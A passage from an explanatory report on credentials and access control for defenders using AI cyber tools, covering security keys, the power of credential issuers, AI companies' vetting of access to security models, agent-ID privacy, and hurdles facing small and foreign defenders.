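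Short lifetimes help much less if the thief controls the computer that receives the new keys, because the thief gets each replacement too. Physical security keys are a partial answer, for the same reason as smart cards. OpenAI requires one for individual members, and anyone who loses all their security keys and recovery codes may lose the account permanently. OpenAI has accepted that false refusal in return for making accounts harder to steal. This is reasonable for a researcher with a spare key, but an agency under attack would need a faster way to regain access.

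### The power of the issuer

Whoever issues these credentials becomes a target, as DigiNotar did. OpenID Connect generally depends on a central provider to issue and validate its tokens. South and colleagues discuss an alternative, verifiable credentials, which different organisations can sign and recipients can check without always contacting a central provider. A break-in at one issuer would then affect only the credentials it issued. But services for renewing and revoking verifiable credentials are less mature, and each recipient still has to decide which issuers to trust.

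An honest issuer also has a lot of power over defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company without access may be unable to match a competitor that has it, and Anthropic, which sells to both, decides who gets it. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

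The companies can reply that they are responsible for what their models do and that nobody else was ready to do the vetting. That is a good argument for the first few months. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be better suited to large security projects of this kind. Such a body could at least hear appeals. At present, an organisation that Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

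### Privacy

Identifiers for AI systems could also be used to track people. Chan and colleagues warn that services could record an assistant's ID wherever it appears, as cookies do with people across websites, and that a government could force an AI company to reveal whose assistant it is. They therefore recommend IDs mainly where an AI system can do a lot of harm, such as in large payments, and would still let systems without IDs use services. Verifiable credentials also allow selective disclosure, so an agent could prove that it has permission to act without revealing everything else about its user.

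A government agency that wants to shut down someone's server has a much weaker claim to anonymity than a person who uses an assistant to book a holiday, but it may still have secrets to protect. If an outside provider ran the status service, it would see which cloud companies were checking the responder's credentials and could guess where the investigation was heading. Cloud companies could instead download the full revocation list to hide which credential they were checking, but the delay between downloads would make the agency somewhat less secure.

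### Small and foreign defenders

Requirements that keep out impostors also tend to favour large, established organisations. Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's two higher tiers or, normally, for Daybreak Red. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, and a talented newcomer may have none of these. A new firm could instead qualify with just a recent credit for finding a software flaw, which is the fairest route because it rewards ability rather than size.

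Anthropic and OpenAI both offer financial help. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits and critical infrastructure organisations to request subsidised access. Credits make the models more affordable, but they don't help defenders who can't pass the checks.

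Foreign defenders face a further difficulty because Daybreak isn't available in every region, and a foreign power company that wants Anthropic's Specialized tier has to submit to a review involving the US government. Anthropic did extend Glasswing in June to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly received access. Those are close American partners, so the expansion is little evidence of how an equally genuine defender in a country on poor terms with Washington would fare.

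Local issuers could solve part of this problem. A national agency could vouch for the defenders in its own country, and an AI or cloud company abroad could recognise the agency's signature. But the company would still have to decide whether it trusts that government to tell defenders from attackers, and whether an order that is lawful in that country has legal force where the server is.
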